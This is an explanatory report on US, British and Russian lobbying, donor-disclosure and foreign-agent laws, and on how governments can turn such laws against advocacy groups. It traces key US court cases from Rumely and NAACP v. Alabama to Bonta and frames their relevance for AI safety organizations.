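# Disclosure and foreign-agent laws used against advocacy groups, and what they could mean for AI safety organizations

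## How disclosure laws work and how they can be turned against a group

Disclosure laws require people and organizations that try to influence public policy to reveal what they lobby for, who funds them, or on whose behalf they act. Most democracies have such laws, and so do many non-democracies. The laws can apply to companies and trade unions as well as to advocacy groups, which are organizations that press for changes in law or policy without seeking office. They usually don't ban any activity, so a group that files the right forms on time may continue its work.

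Some governments have used disclosure and foreign-agent laws to discredit or exhaust groups they dislike, and a statute's wording does not always show whether it serves that purpose. This matters to organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because many of them depend on grants from a few large donors and some take money or direction from abroad.

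### Lobbying, donors and foreign ties

Lobbying disclosure covers contact with officials, donor disclosure covers a group's funding, and foreign-agent registration covers ties to governments or people abroad. For each kind of law, it matters what triggers the duty to disclose, what the group must report, and who can read the report. It also matters whether the group must carry a label, what the penalty is, and how much officials can decide for themselves.

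The main federal lobbying law in the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), uses fairly mechanical tests to determine who must register. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid for the work, makes more than one contact with a covered official for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three months. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and senior people in the executive branch. The lobbyist's employer must register within 45 days unless the sums are small. For example, an organization with its own lobbyists is exempt while it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Quarterly reports, which anyone can search online, then list the client, the lobbyists, the issues, the agencies and houses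 of Congress they approached, and the amount of money. The law attaches no label to those who register. A knowing failure to comply can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt one up to five years in prison.

The two congressional offices that receive the filings cannot issue binding rules or punish anyone. They write to people who have not filed, and if they get no proper answer within 60 days, they refer them to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, who can sue or prosecute but seldom does. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the yearly audit by Congress's watchdog office, counted 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025. Officials reported no civil or criminal enforcement action in 2025.

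The lobbying register does not usually show who funds an advocacy group. The guidance treats "merely donating or paying dues" as a passive role. The filer must name an outside organization only if it contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and also helps to plan, supervise or control it. American lobbying law thus distinguishes funding a group from directing it, and much of the trouble with foreign-agent laws arises when legislators drop that distinction.

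Information about donors comes from tax and election law instead. American tax-exempt groups generally file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and both the group and the IRS must make it public. One attachment covers large donors, generally those who gave at least $5,000 in the year. What becomes of their names depends on the group's legal form, as Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, sets out for Congress. The forms take their names from paragraphs of the tax code:

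| | Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Allowed, if not a substantial part of its activities | Taxed at 20 percent from the first dollar | Unlimited, if related to its purpose |
| Supporting candidates | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if not its main activity |
| Large donors' names go to the IRS | Yes | Yes | No, but the group keeps them on file for inspection |
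| Large donors' names are public | No | Yes | No |

A group that fails to make its return public faces a penalty of only $20 a day, up to $10,000. The greater threat is losing its tax exemption. Officials have wide discretion here because they decide whether a 501(c)(4) is "primarily" engaged in social welfare by weighing all the facts of the case, not by applying a fixed percentage. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s*, a federal court in September 2025 found the IRS standard for political activity unconstitutionally vague. The ruling covers only the group that sued, and a clause in congressional spending laws bars the IRS from writing a clearer standard.

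Election law requires more disclosure. Super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums for advertising independent of the candidates, must disclose their contributors. *Campaign Finance Law* (Whitaker, 2023) notes that a 501(c)(4) that buys election advertising must also report to the Federal Election Commission, though its reports do not always reveal where the money came from.

Foreign-agent laws differ most in what triggers them. Under Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, anyone who agrees to influence British politics at the instruction of a foreign state must register the agreement within 28 days, according to the British government's *Factsheet* (2025). The registrant names the other party and describes the planned activity. The scheme requires no label, and a public statement needs no registration if it is already clear which state is behind it. Failure to register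 can bring up to two years in prison. For states and state-controlled bodies that the government has specified, the duty also covers other activities, registration must come before the work starts, and the maximum sentence rises to five years. Much of the government's discretion lies in choosing those states. The public register had only 11 entries in March 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* page, though the government withholds some registrations.

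Russia's 2012 law required any group that took foreign funding and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as a foreign agent and label all its communications, according to CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society organizations. The law applied even if nobody abroad had asked the group for anything. CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society's lifeline* lists Nicaragua, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and El Salvador among the countries that have passed foreign-agent laws since 2020. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) falls between the British and Russian laws, since foreign money alone does not trigger it but acting at a foreign nonprofit's "request" may.

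The label reaches the many people who never open a register, because it is printed across the top of the leaflets they read. "Foreign agent" sounds like "spy" to most people. Human Rights Watch's *Foreign Agent Laws Authoritarian Playbook* (2024) describes how this framing helps governments isolate their critics as "trojan horses".

### The case for disclosure and the case for privacy

People reasonably judge a message partly by its source. A voter who sees an advertisement against a mining tax is missing something relevant if they cannot tell whether a taxpayers' association or a mining company paid for it. Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) identifies informing voters and limiting corruption as the two standing aims of American campaign finance law. Disclosure helps limit corruption because an official who does favors for a donor is easier to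 catch when journalists can compare the gifts with the official's decisions.

Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) affiliated with a Republican super PAC, reported spending more than $6 million to support or oppose candidates in Ohio's 2012 Senate race. It named no donors for that spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure*.

Covert foreign campaigns exist too. In 2018 American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, over an operation in which staff posed online as American activists. A registration requirement lets prosecutors charge such operators without showing that anything they wrote was false, and it leaves their audience free to read the material. But people who intend to deceive do not register, so honest groups do most of the filing, and deterring the others depends on somebody finding them.

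The argument for privacy starts with the risk of reprisal. Donors to an unpopular cause may lose customers, jobs or their safety. The US Supreme Court recognized this danger in NAACP v. Alabama (1958), when it let a civil rights organization withhold its membership list from a hostile state government. Disclosure can also harm people who are not donors. ICNL (2026), a center for nonprofit law, gives the example of a human rights dissident whose life could be in danger if an American group had to report their contacts. It adds that some employees fear lasting damage to their careers if their names appear on a foreign-agent filing. When such fears lead people to give up lawful speech, giving or membership, lawyers call it a chilling effect. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do.

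Heavy reporting duties can also threaten a group's ability to operate at all, as ECNL's *Enabling the flow of donations* warns. American lobbying reports do not seem to be that heavy, since 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question called compliance very or somewhat easy. But GAO drew its sample from existing filers, many of them professional firms with staff to handle the reports. A five-person charity would probably find compliance harder, which is a good reason for spending thresholds like the LDA's.

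The case for disclosure is strongest when the sums are large, an election is near or a foreign state is directing the activity. It is weakest for small donors to a cause that the authorities dislike. The OSCE, the intergovernmental security organization to which the United States, Russia and most of Europe belong, has published a legal analysis that puts the burden of justification on the state. Under this analysis, transparency of funding can only be a means to a legitimate aim, such as preventing corruption, and the state must show a concrete threat before imposing new duties on all associations.

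### Why a few large funders make a group vulnerable

Many American causes use several legal forms at once. A private foundation supplies the money, a public charity does research and education, and a 501(c)(4) with an overlapping board does the heavier lobbying. This is lawful, and the tax rules more or less encourage it, because each form may do things the others may not.

A charity can also get well over half its budget from one foundation and still count as a public charity with the IRS. To qualify, it must get at least a third of its contributions from the general public, government or nonprofit intermediaries, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test*. Council on Foundations' *Providing Large Grants to Small Grantees* says the share can fall to 10 percent if the charity can show that it is trying to broaden its support.

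New projects often aren't separate legal entities. They work through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for them, usually for a percentage. The sponsor employs the staff or signs the contracts, and its tax return includes the project's income and spending without listing them separately. This is a sensible way for a small team with a grant and no accountant to begin. But it can look like concealment to outsiders, because the project has its own name and website and takes positions on legislation, yet has no public accounts.

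Private foundations list their grants in public tax returns, so a hostile researcher can draw an accurate diagram linking one foundation to twenty organizations. The diagram doesn't show whether the foundation funded people who already held these views or told them what to think. Some funders do give instructions, but the grant agreements, board minutes and emails that could settle the question are mostly private. A group with ten thousand small donors can point to them as evidence of its independence, but a group with one large donor has to prove that the donor doesn't direct its work. If that donor lives abroad, critics can also use the diagram to call the group foreign.

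### Three ways to turn a law against a group

A disclosure law is turned against a group when someone uses it to damage the group rather than to inform the public.

The most direct method is to write a law that fits the target. Suppose a river-protection group, with a grant from a Dutch foundation, wins a lawsuit against a state dam. Within months, parliament orders every association that gets a fifth of its budget from abroad and comments on "water policy" to register as a foreign agent. The dam's foreign contractors lobby on the same policy every week, but the law does not cover them because they are companies. The law names no one, but perhaps three organizations in the country meet its terms. Real laws are often drafted more loosely, with much the same result. The Conversation's *Why the growing number of foreign agent laws around the world* argues that vague terms such as "political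 activity" and "foreign influence" let officials decide case by case who is an agent. The article finds the laws of more democratic countries just as broad, but the consequences worse under more authoritarian governments.

Officials can target a group without a new law by enforcing an existing one selectively. Suppose a lobbying statute has applied to everyone for twenty years and half the registered groups file late. A new housing minister takes office, and the only group fined is the tenants' union that campaigned against the appointment. The union did file late, so its best defense is that officials spared everyone else for political reasons, but the proof is in the officials' own files. Selective enforcement is easiest when many people break a rule and few are penalized. Of the lobbying referrals that GAO counted, only about 46 percent had ended in compliance by December 2025. Nothing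 in the audit suggests political selection, and many of the open cases concern people who have changed jobs, but an official who wanted a pretext would have thousands to choose from. In tax enforcement, the concern is no longer only hypothetical. Steptoe cites a Wall Street Journal report of October 2025 that the Trump administration sought to install allies in the IRS's criminal division to pursue left-leaning groups and Democratic donors. The firm called the scope and intent of the administration's actions unclear but told its clients to prepare for more audits.

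An accusation can damage a group even if nobody enforces the law. Suppose a legislator publishes a letter asking prosecutors to find out whether a food-safety group secretly works for a foreign government, citing a Danish grant that the group lists on its own website. Prosecutors never open a case, but a university withdraws an invitation, two donors move their money elsewhere and the director spends the spring with lawyers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observes that stigmatizing talk about such groups can chill civic life and prepare the public for harsher measures. The accuser still needs a law to cite, preferably a broad one with prison terms, because a "possible violation of federal law" sounds more serious than a dislike of the group's funders. Courts can strike down a bad statute or throw out a biased prosecution, but a group that is never charged has no decision to appeal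 and no trial in which to clear its name.

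## Rules on grassroots lobbying in the United States

In grassroots lobbying, an advocacy group uses advertisements, leaflets or paid phone calls to ask members of the public to contact their senators or representatives. Federal lobbying law does not require a group to register because of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying* explains that the LDA's duties begin only with direct contact between lobbyists and officials. An organization that runs only public campaigns therefore does not have to register under the LDA, however much it spends, and neither does a firm that only runs such campaigns for clients. Registering can still be useful, because it can exempt some agents of foreign clients from FARA.

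Two Supreme Court decisions of the 1950s opened this gap, and Congress has since passed up three chances to close it.

### Rumely and Harriss

The first federal lobbying law, passed in 1946, covered anyone who raised money to influence legislation "directly or indirectly". The Committee for Constitutional Government, which sold conservative books and pamphlets in bulk, registered under protest. The law required it to report every contribution of $500 or more. The group then began accepting payments above $490 only if the payer earmarked the money for distributing its publications. It called these payments sales and left them out of its reports. One buyer had a book against compulsory medical insurance sent to 15,550 libraries.

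In 1950 a House committee investigating lobbying demanded that a group name everyone who had paid it $1,000 or more since the start of 1947, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Rumely v. United States* (1952). Edward Rumely, the group's secretary, offered to disclose its total income but refused to name the people who had bought its books. A court convicted him of withholding evidence from Congress, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to six months in prison.

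The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Rumely in 1953 without deciding whether the Constitution protected him. The House had authorized its committee to study "lobbying activities". Justice Frankfurter read the phrase to mean only representations made directly to Congress, its members or its committees, so the committee had no power to ask about book buyers. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought the House had clearly meant to authorize the wider inquiry, but that the First Amendment forbade it. Douglas feared that people might be subpoenaed soon after buying a pamphlet.

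The $490 policy looks like a way of hiding donors, and the committee had a fair reason to want to know who was paying for mass mailings on pending bills. But a list of people who buy political books is dangerous for any government to have, especially when the books criticize that government.

A year later the Court applied the same reading to the 1946 law itself. Prosecutors had charged several people and a Texas farm group with failing to report their efforts to raise agricultural prices through legislation. Some of the money had paid for face-to-face lobbying, but much of it went on getting other people to write to Congress. A lower court threw out the charges because it found the law unconstitutional. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Harriss* (1954), a majority of five justices to three saved the law by shrinking it. On their reading, it applied only to someone who met three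 conditions:

- The person had solicited, collected or received contributions.
- One of the main purposes of the person, or of the contributions, was to influence legislation.
- The intended method was direct communication with members of Congress.

The Court held that the law, limited to direct communication with Congress, did not violate the First Amendment. Chief Justice Warren reasoned that legislators cannot investigate all the pressures on them, and that Congress had asked only for the names of hired lobbyists, who was paying them and how much. The dissenters objected that the Court had rewritten the statute. Douglas pointed out that the words "direct communication with Congress" do not appear in it, and the dissenters argued that Congress had been as worried about indirect pressure as about direct pressure.

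*Harriss* leaves Congress some room to regulate grassroots lobbying. The opinion counted among the "direct" pressures those that lobbyists exert through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign", roughly what people now call astroturfing. Relying on that phrase and later state cases, the Congressional Research Service concluded in 2008 that a carefully drafted federal disclosure law would probably survive a general challenge. Such a law would have to cover only people who are paid for a certain amount of this work, and exempt groups that merely discuss policy. Since then, the main obstacle to passing one has been political.

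### Three failures in Congress

By the 1990s almost everyone in Congress agreed that the 1946 law had failed. Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, estimated that perhaps three-quarters of Washington's professional lobbyists were not registered. The Senate passed his replacement bill 95 to 2 in 1993.

The final version, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (1994), covered grassroots campaigns. Only registered lobbyists would have had to report them, and only when the campaign supported direct lobbying. They would have had to name any outside firm hired to run the campaign, list the issues it worked on and estimate the total cost. The bill defined grassroots communications broadly, as any attempt to influence legislation by affecting public opinion, even if the message didn't ask anyone to act.

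Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking Republican in the House, and the radio host Rush Limbaugh led the opposition. They warned that citizens who visited Congress would have to register and that groups would have to reveal their members. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP Filibuster All but Kills Lobby Reform* (1994) reported that the Christian Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined the campaign. Levin replied in the Congressional Record's *Lobbying Disclosure Conference Report* (1994) that only people whom a client paid to make lobbying contacts would have to register, and that the bill required no membership lists.

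Levin was right about the text on both points, but the bill still failed to advance. On October 6 the Senate voted 52 to 46 to end debate, eight votes short of the 60 it needed, and a second attempt the next day also fell short, at 55 to 42. The grassroots rules may not have been the only reason. The bill would also have banned most gifts from lobbyists, an election was a month away, and Democrats who offered to drop the disputed provisions expected Republicans to refuse. Republicans denied that their objections were a pretext and offered to pass the gift ban separately.

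Because grassroots lobbying rules had been disputed the year before, the sponsors left them out of the bill that became the LDA in 1995, and it passed the Senate 98 to 0. Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, told the Senate that grassroots rules had been the "main bone of contention" in 1994, according to the Congressional Record's *Lobbying Reform*.

A scandal involving the lobbyist Jack Abramoff reopened the question. He had channeled millions of dollars from tribes with casinos through nonprofit groups that claimed to oppose gambling. The tribes' real aim was to stop rival casinos, according to Baptist News Global's *Conservative, libertarian groups force amendment to lobbying-reform bill* (2007). Senator John McCain, whose committee investigated the affair, described sham Christian organizations that amounted to a box of cell phones in a desk drawer.

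Under Section 220 of the 2007 ethics bill, as considered by the U.S. Senate (2007), a firm that ran grassroots campaigns for clients would have had to register within 45 days of its first engagement if it received or spent at least $25,000 on them in a quarter. Registered lobbyists would have had to estimate their grassroots spending separately and report how much of it went to advertising. The section exempted appeals to fewer than 500 people and messages to a group's own members, including anyone who had given the group more than a nominal amount of money or time.

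Those limits did not reassure advocacy groups. The ACLU and the League of Conservation Voters opposed the section, as did Focus on the Family and National Right to Life, according to The Washington Times (2007). The National Association of Manufacturers also opposed it.

In *Support Bennett Amendment S.A. 20 to S.1*, a letter to senators, the ACLU argued that an employee it paid more than $25,000 to encourage letter-writing might count as a "grassroots lobbying firm" under the bill, because existing law treats a group with its own lobbyists as its own client. It also thought that emailing activists who had asked for alerts but paid no dues might trigger reporting. The Congressional Research Service later read this section of the bill more narrowly, as excluding groups that campaigned only for themselves with their own staff. Still, a small group could not have known in advance which reading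 officials would adopt, and the bill carried fines of up to $200,000.

Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican and former lobbyist, moved to strike the section. He argued in the Congressional Record (2007) that the rule was unnecessary because congressional staff immediately recognize fake campaigns by their identical letters. He also gave the example of a neighborhood group that becomes a paid lobbyist by buying a mailing list, but he ignored the $25,000 threshold. Madia (2007), in *Misinformation Campaign Defeats Grassroots Lobbying Disclosure in Senate*, blamed such claims for the section's defeat, though he conceded that the drafting was confusing. Madia wrote for OMB Watch, a group that supported disclosure.

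The Senate struck section 220 on January 18, 2007, by a vote of 55 to 43. Every Republican present voted to remove it, including McCain, who had proposed a similar rule in 2005. Baptist Press listed the seven Democrats who joined them. The rest of the bill then passed 96 to 2, and the law Congress enacted that September contained no grassroots provision.

### The tax limit on charities

Charities do have to account for grassroots lobbying, but to the IRS. The default test of a "substantial part" has no fixed meaning, but section 501(h) of the tax code lets most public charities choose a spending limit instead. The limit depends on what the charity spends on its exempt purposes in the year, and the permitted share falls as that spending rises. For a charity that spends $2 million, the sum works as follows:

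| Exempt-purpose spending | Share allowed | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20 percent | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15 percent | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10 percent | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5 percent | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

The charity may spend up to a quarter of its $250,000 lobbying limit, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying. It could spend the whole $250,000 on meetings with legislators, or $62,500 on public appeals and $187,500 on meetings. If it spent $80,000 on public appeals and nothing on meetings, it would be under the overall limit but $17,500 over the grassroots limit, and it would owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $4,375. A charity that regularly exceeds either limit by more than half can lose its tax exemption.

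Under IRS rules, an advertisement that argues for a particular bill is grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages readers to act, for example by telling them to contact legislators, printing a telephone number, attaching a petition or naming undecided legislators. A charity can therefore spend far more than $62,500 telling the public that a bill is dangerous, provided it does not encourage them to act. Companies face no such cap, and supporters of section 220 complained that companies did not even have to report their spending on public campaigns.

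### Washington and New York

Many states regulate grassroots lobbying, although Congress does not. Washington State requires the sponsor of a "program addressed to the public" to register if a substantial part of the program aims primarily to influence legislation and its cost passes a threshold. When two activist groups challenged the law in 2010, the threshold was $500 in one month or $1,000 in three. The sponsor must identify itself, the people it hires to run the campaign, and contributors.

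Washington's supreme court had upheld an earlier version of the rule in 1974, in a case brought by the conservative group Young Americans for Freedom. The judges thought that striking it down would leave a loophole for indirect lobbying. But they limited the duty to name contributors to those who gave to the particular campaign or earmarked money for it, so the group could keep its general membership list private.

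In the 2010 challenge, a federal trial court upheld the law, but in 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case because the two groups had not clearly shown that they planned to do anything the law covered. It also ordered the trial judge to vacate the ruling, according to the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented the groups. Later challengers can therefore start afresh.

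New York's lobbying law covers public appeals as well as meetings, and it requires lobbyists to register once their pay and expenses exceed $5,000 a year. A federal court upheld an earlier version in 1982, after interpreting it to exclude general discussion of public issues. Since 2016, organizations have generally had to name sources that gave them more than $2,500 if they spend more than $15,000 a year on lobbying and that amount is at least 3 percent of their total spending. Charities are exempt from this requirement, and regulators may exempt a 501(c)(4) whose cause exposes its donors to reprisals.

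The state went further that year with two provisions aimed at nonprofit groups. If a charity gave more than $2,500 in staff time or other support to a 501(c)(4) that lobbied, the charity had to name its own larger donors. Any 501(c)(4) that spent more than $10,000 a year on public communications about officials' positions or legislation had to name everyone who had given it $1,000 or more.

A federal court struck down both provisions in *Citizens Union v. Attorney General* (2019), applying exacting scrutiny, the test for compelled disclosure. Under the first provision, donors to the charity might know nothing about the lobbying of the group it helped, so disclosing their names did little to inform voters about who was behind that lobbying. The second provision was so broad that it covered ordinary commentary on public issues.

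Other courts have mostly sided with the states. The Eighth Circuit upheld Minnesota's law in 1985, in a case over letters the National Rifle Association had sent to about 54,000 of its own members there, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's in 1996. The Eleventh Circuit thought the public interest in disclosure might be even stronger for indirect pressure, because it is harder to trace. Both decisions predate *AFPF v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court made exacting scrutiny harder to pass. State rules seem safest when they require disclosure of who paid for a particular campaign, while a requirement to disclose all of a group's donors is much harder to defend in court.

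### Burden and astroturf

In *Campaign Finance Red Tape* (2007), Jeffrey Milyo, an economist at the University of Missouri, tried to measure how hard disclosure forms are to fill in. He gave 255 people a simple scenario about a group campaigning on a ballot measure and asked them to complete the real forms used in California, Colorado or Missouri. On average they got 41 percent of the tasks right, and nobody completed the forms without error. In *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (2010), Milyo surveyed state lobbying laws and found that 36 states regulated grassroots lobbying, either explicitly or through broad wording.

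The Institute for Justice, which published both studies, sues states over laws of this kind, which is a reason to read the studies carefully but not to dismiss them. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used campaign finance forms, which differ from grassroots lobbying reports. The participants were also beginners working alone, while a real group could call the regulator or learn from its first mistake. The result is still bad enough to matter for volunteers who face a fine for getting a form wrong, but it is much less relevant to a public relations firm with a compliance department.

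The case for disclosure is mainly about such firms. In 1991 the Senate voted by a large majority to force down credit card interest rates. The banks hired Jack Bonner, whose company specialized in producing what looked like spontaneous public anger. According to a Chicago Tribune article that Levin put into the Congressional Record, Bonner's staff made more than 10,000 calls in four days to voters in the districts of ten members of the House Banking Committee. The callers warned that millions of people might lose their cards and connected willing voters directly to their representatives' offices. The bankers' association later admitted it had no firm evidence for the warning.

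Each caller here was a real constituent with a sincere worry, so the staff's ability to spot a fake, which Bennett trusted, would not have helped much. The representative did not know that the banks had paid for the calls. A rule like section 220 would have disclosed that without naming any voters. Maurer (2010), which opposes such rules, quotes a supporter of them who made the same complaint about the campaigns over health care: "we don't know what's going on because there's no mandatory disclosure". This argument is much stronger for a firm that earns $25,000 a quarter than for neighbors who spend $500 on leaflets, so the threshold for disclosure matters much more than the principle of requiring it.

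The court cases offer little evidence that officials have enforced grassroots rules selectively against groups they dislike. The state rulings that the Congressional Research Service reviewed dealt with what the laws required of everyone, and none depended on proof that regulators had singled out a group. The clearest warning is still the case of Rumely, whose group campaigned against the New Deal. *The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy*, a law firm's history that strongly favors his side, traces the pressure on the group back to 1938. That year Sherman Minton, a Democratic senator who led an inquiry into lobbying, sent staff to search the group's records and obtained Rumely's tax returns from the Treasury. These were congressional investigations, not a regulator's enforcement of a filing rule, but they show how easily an inquiry into lobbying can become an inquiry into a government's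 critics. Washington's low threshold would let an official with similar motives choose among many small groups.

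## Donor disclosure in the United States, from civil rights groups to election spending

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's best-known civil rights organization, from the state. The group had worked there since 1918 without filing the papers required of out-of-state corporations, because it believed the requirement did not apply to it. Patterson's complaint cited the missing papers, but also the group's help for Black students seeking to enter the state university and its support for a boycott of Montgomery's buses. The day he sued, a state judge ordered the NAACP to stop work in Alabama without hearing its side.

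Patterson then demanded the group's bank statements, leases and other records, along with the names and addresses of all its members and agents in Alabama. The NAACP eventually handed over nearly everything except the names of its ordinary members. The judge fined it $10,000 for contempt of court, and raised the fine to $100,000 (more than $1 million today) when it still withheld the list. Under Alabama law, a group in contempt could not get a hearing on whether the order to stop work was lawful.

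### What the Court decided in NAACP v. Alabama

The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the fine in 1958. Justice Harlan wrote that people often need to join together to make their views heard, and that a state can discourage them from joining by exposing members as well as by banning the group. The NAACP had shown, and Alabama had not disputed, that members whose names became known in the past had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence. Alabama argued that private citizens had done these things, not the state. Harlan answered that the private reprisals could begin only after the state had forced the disclosure of members' names.

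The Court then considered why Alabama needed the list. Patterson's only stated purpose was to find out whether the NAACP was doing business in the state without filing the proper papers. But the NAACP had already admitted that it was active there and had offered to file them, so the names of ordinary members would have added almost nothing.

The ruling protects ordinary supporters of a lawful group when the state has little use for their names, but it does not give an organization a general right to keep its affairs secret. The NAACP had given Alabama the names of its directors and officers, the number of its members in the state and the amount they paid in dues, and the Court saw no constitutional problem with that. Harlan also declined to overrule a 1928 decision that had let New York demand the membership list of the Ku Klux Klan, a group with a record of violence.

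Even after the NAACP won, the order against its activities stayed in force while the state courts delayed. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *NAACP v. Alabama*, the group resumed work in Alabama in 1964, eight years after Patterson sued.

### Why election spending is treated differently

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Court applied the same principles to donors and reached the opposite result. A federal law required candidates and political committees to report the name and address of everyone who gave more than $100 in a year, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) published the reports. The justices accepted that a list of donations can reveal a person's beliefs as clearly as a membership list, but they upheld the law under exacting scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021)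 lists the three interests that justified it: informing voters about where campaign money comes from, deterring corruption, and gathering the evidence needed to enforce contribution limits.

The challengers included small parties that feared for their supporters, but they had no evidence of anything like the reprisals in Alabama. The Court said a group could still win an exemption later if it showed a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose its contributors to threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private people.

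The Socialist Workers Party met that standard in *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982). The party had about 60 members in Ohio, and state law required it to name its donors and the people it paid. It gave the courts evidence of hate mail, threatening calls, shots fired at one of its offices, members who had lost their jobs, and a long FBI program to disrupt it. The justices agreed that Ohio could not demand the donors' names. Six of them also exempted the names of people the party paid, since a printer or landlord could suffer for doing business with the party.

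*Brown* shows how much harassment a group may have to endure before it qualifies for protection. That protection can also lapse. The FEC gave the Socialist Workers Party a similar exemption from federal reporting in 1979 and renewed it several times, but ended it in 2017 after finding too little recent evidence of harassment. Such an exemption suits a small, hated party that can document past harassment, but it offers little to a respectable policy group whose donors only fear that an official might single them out one day.

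*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) freed companies, unions and nonprofit corporations, by a vote of 5 to 4, to spend without limit on election messages, provided they act independently of candidates. On disclosure, eight of the nine justices agreed that Congress could require Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, to report the funding of its advertisements for a film attacking Hillary Clinton and to identify itself in them. Justice Kennedy reasoned that disclosure does not prevent anyone from speaking, and that the internet lets voters learn quickly who is paying for a message. Citizens United had disclosed donors for years and could not point to any who had suffered for it. Justice Thomas dissented on this point, citing the threats and boycotts that followed the publication of donors' names in California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage.

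Kennedy's argument depended on voters learning who was paying, and often they did not. Under FEC rules at the time, a nonprofit that bought election advertising generally had to name only donors who had given for that advertising. A donor who gave $1 million for "general support" could stay anonymous. Crossroads GPS could therefore spend millions on Ohio's 2012 Senate race without naming any donors. After a watchdog group complained about that case, a federal judge struck down part of the rules in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. A nonprofit that openly urges people to vote for or against a candidate now has to name more of its donors. Neither ruling solved the problem of money that passes through another organization first.

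### Bonta and California's donor lists

The next large case concerned charity regulation rather than elections. Charities name their large donors to the IRS on a confidential attachment called Schedule B. California also required charities that raised money there to send a copy to the state attorney general, whose office used it to police charity fraud. The office did not enforce the rule rigorously until 2010.

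Two conservative groups refused to comply: the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, co-founded by the billionaires Charles and David Koch, and the Thomas More Law Center, a religious-liberty law firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules California may not force Koch-backed charity to reveal its big donors* (2021) notes that they first sued Kamala Harris, a Democrat who was then California's attorney general. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the named defendant was a successor, Rob Bonta.

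Evidence at trial undercut California's best argument, that it would keep the forms secret. The challengers found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on the attorney general's public website, dozens of them the day before trial. An expert witness discovered that changing one digit in a web address opened hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents. The challengers also presented evidence that they and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and physical violence.

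The Court struck down the requirement by 6 votes to 3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). *S. Ct. Strikes Down California Requirement that Charitable Organizations Disclose Major Donors*, a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the main steps of the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a demand for donors' names discourages people from giving even if only officials will see the names, and that promises of secrecy reduce this burden without removing it. The IRS already held the same names, but this did not help California, because each new demand adds to the risk of discouraging donors.

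Earlier cases had required a "substantial relation" between the information and an important public interest. Roberts added that the demand must be narrowly tailored to that interest. A state doesn't have to choose the least intrusive method, as it would under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, but it must show that it did not collect far more than it needed. Only two justices joined Roberts in applying this test to all compelled disclosure. Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, while Justices Alito and Gorsuch thought California's rule would fail under either test.

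California lost because it made little use of the forms. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year and nearly all had to file a Schedule B, but only a small number were the subject of complaints. The trial judge had found no concrete case in which collecting the forms in advance helped an investigation. The state had never seriously considered the alternative of sending a subpoena or an audit letter to a charity it suspected. Roberts concluded that California wanted the forms mainly for convenience. Five of the six justices in the majority struck down the rule for every charity, while Thomas would have protected only the two that sued.

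Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Breyer and Kagan joined, disputed nearly all of this. She thought a group should first have to show that disclosure was likely to harm its donors, since supporters of a mainstream charity may not mind being named and some would like the publicity. She accepted that the two challengers' donors would be at risk if the public learned their names, but believed California had since fixed its security. She also thought the forms were useful. Staff had testified that they consulted them "all the time", and the office received as many as 100 complaints a month. Sending an audit letter instead could tip off a dishonest charity, which might then destroy its records.

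Sotomayor's account of how investigators work is more persuasive than the majority's, because a document can help an inquiry without starting it. But the state had mistakenly put so many of these forms online that it was in a poor position to ask donors to trust it.

The largest change for advocacy groups after *Bonta* is that they can challenge a broad demand for donors' names without showing that anyone has attacked their supporters, and the state must justify the demand. The Socialist Workers had needed a record of threats and firings. Sotomayor warned that the ruling put a "bull's eye" on disclosure rules generally. According to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021), her warning extended to campaign contributions. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Breyer had worried at the hearing that the case was a "stalking horse" for an attack on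 campaign finance laws.

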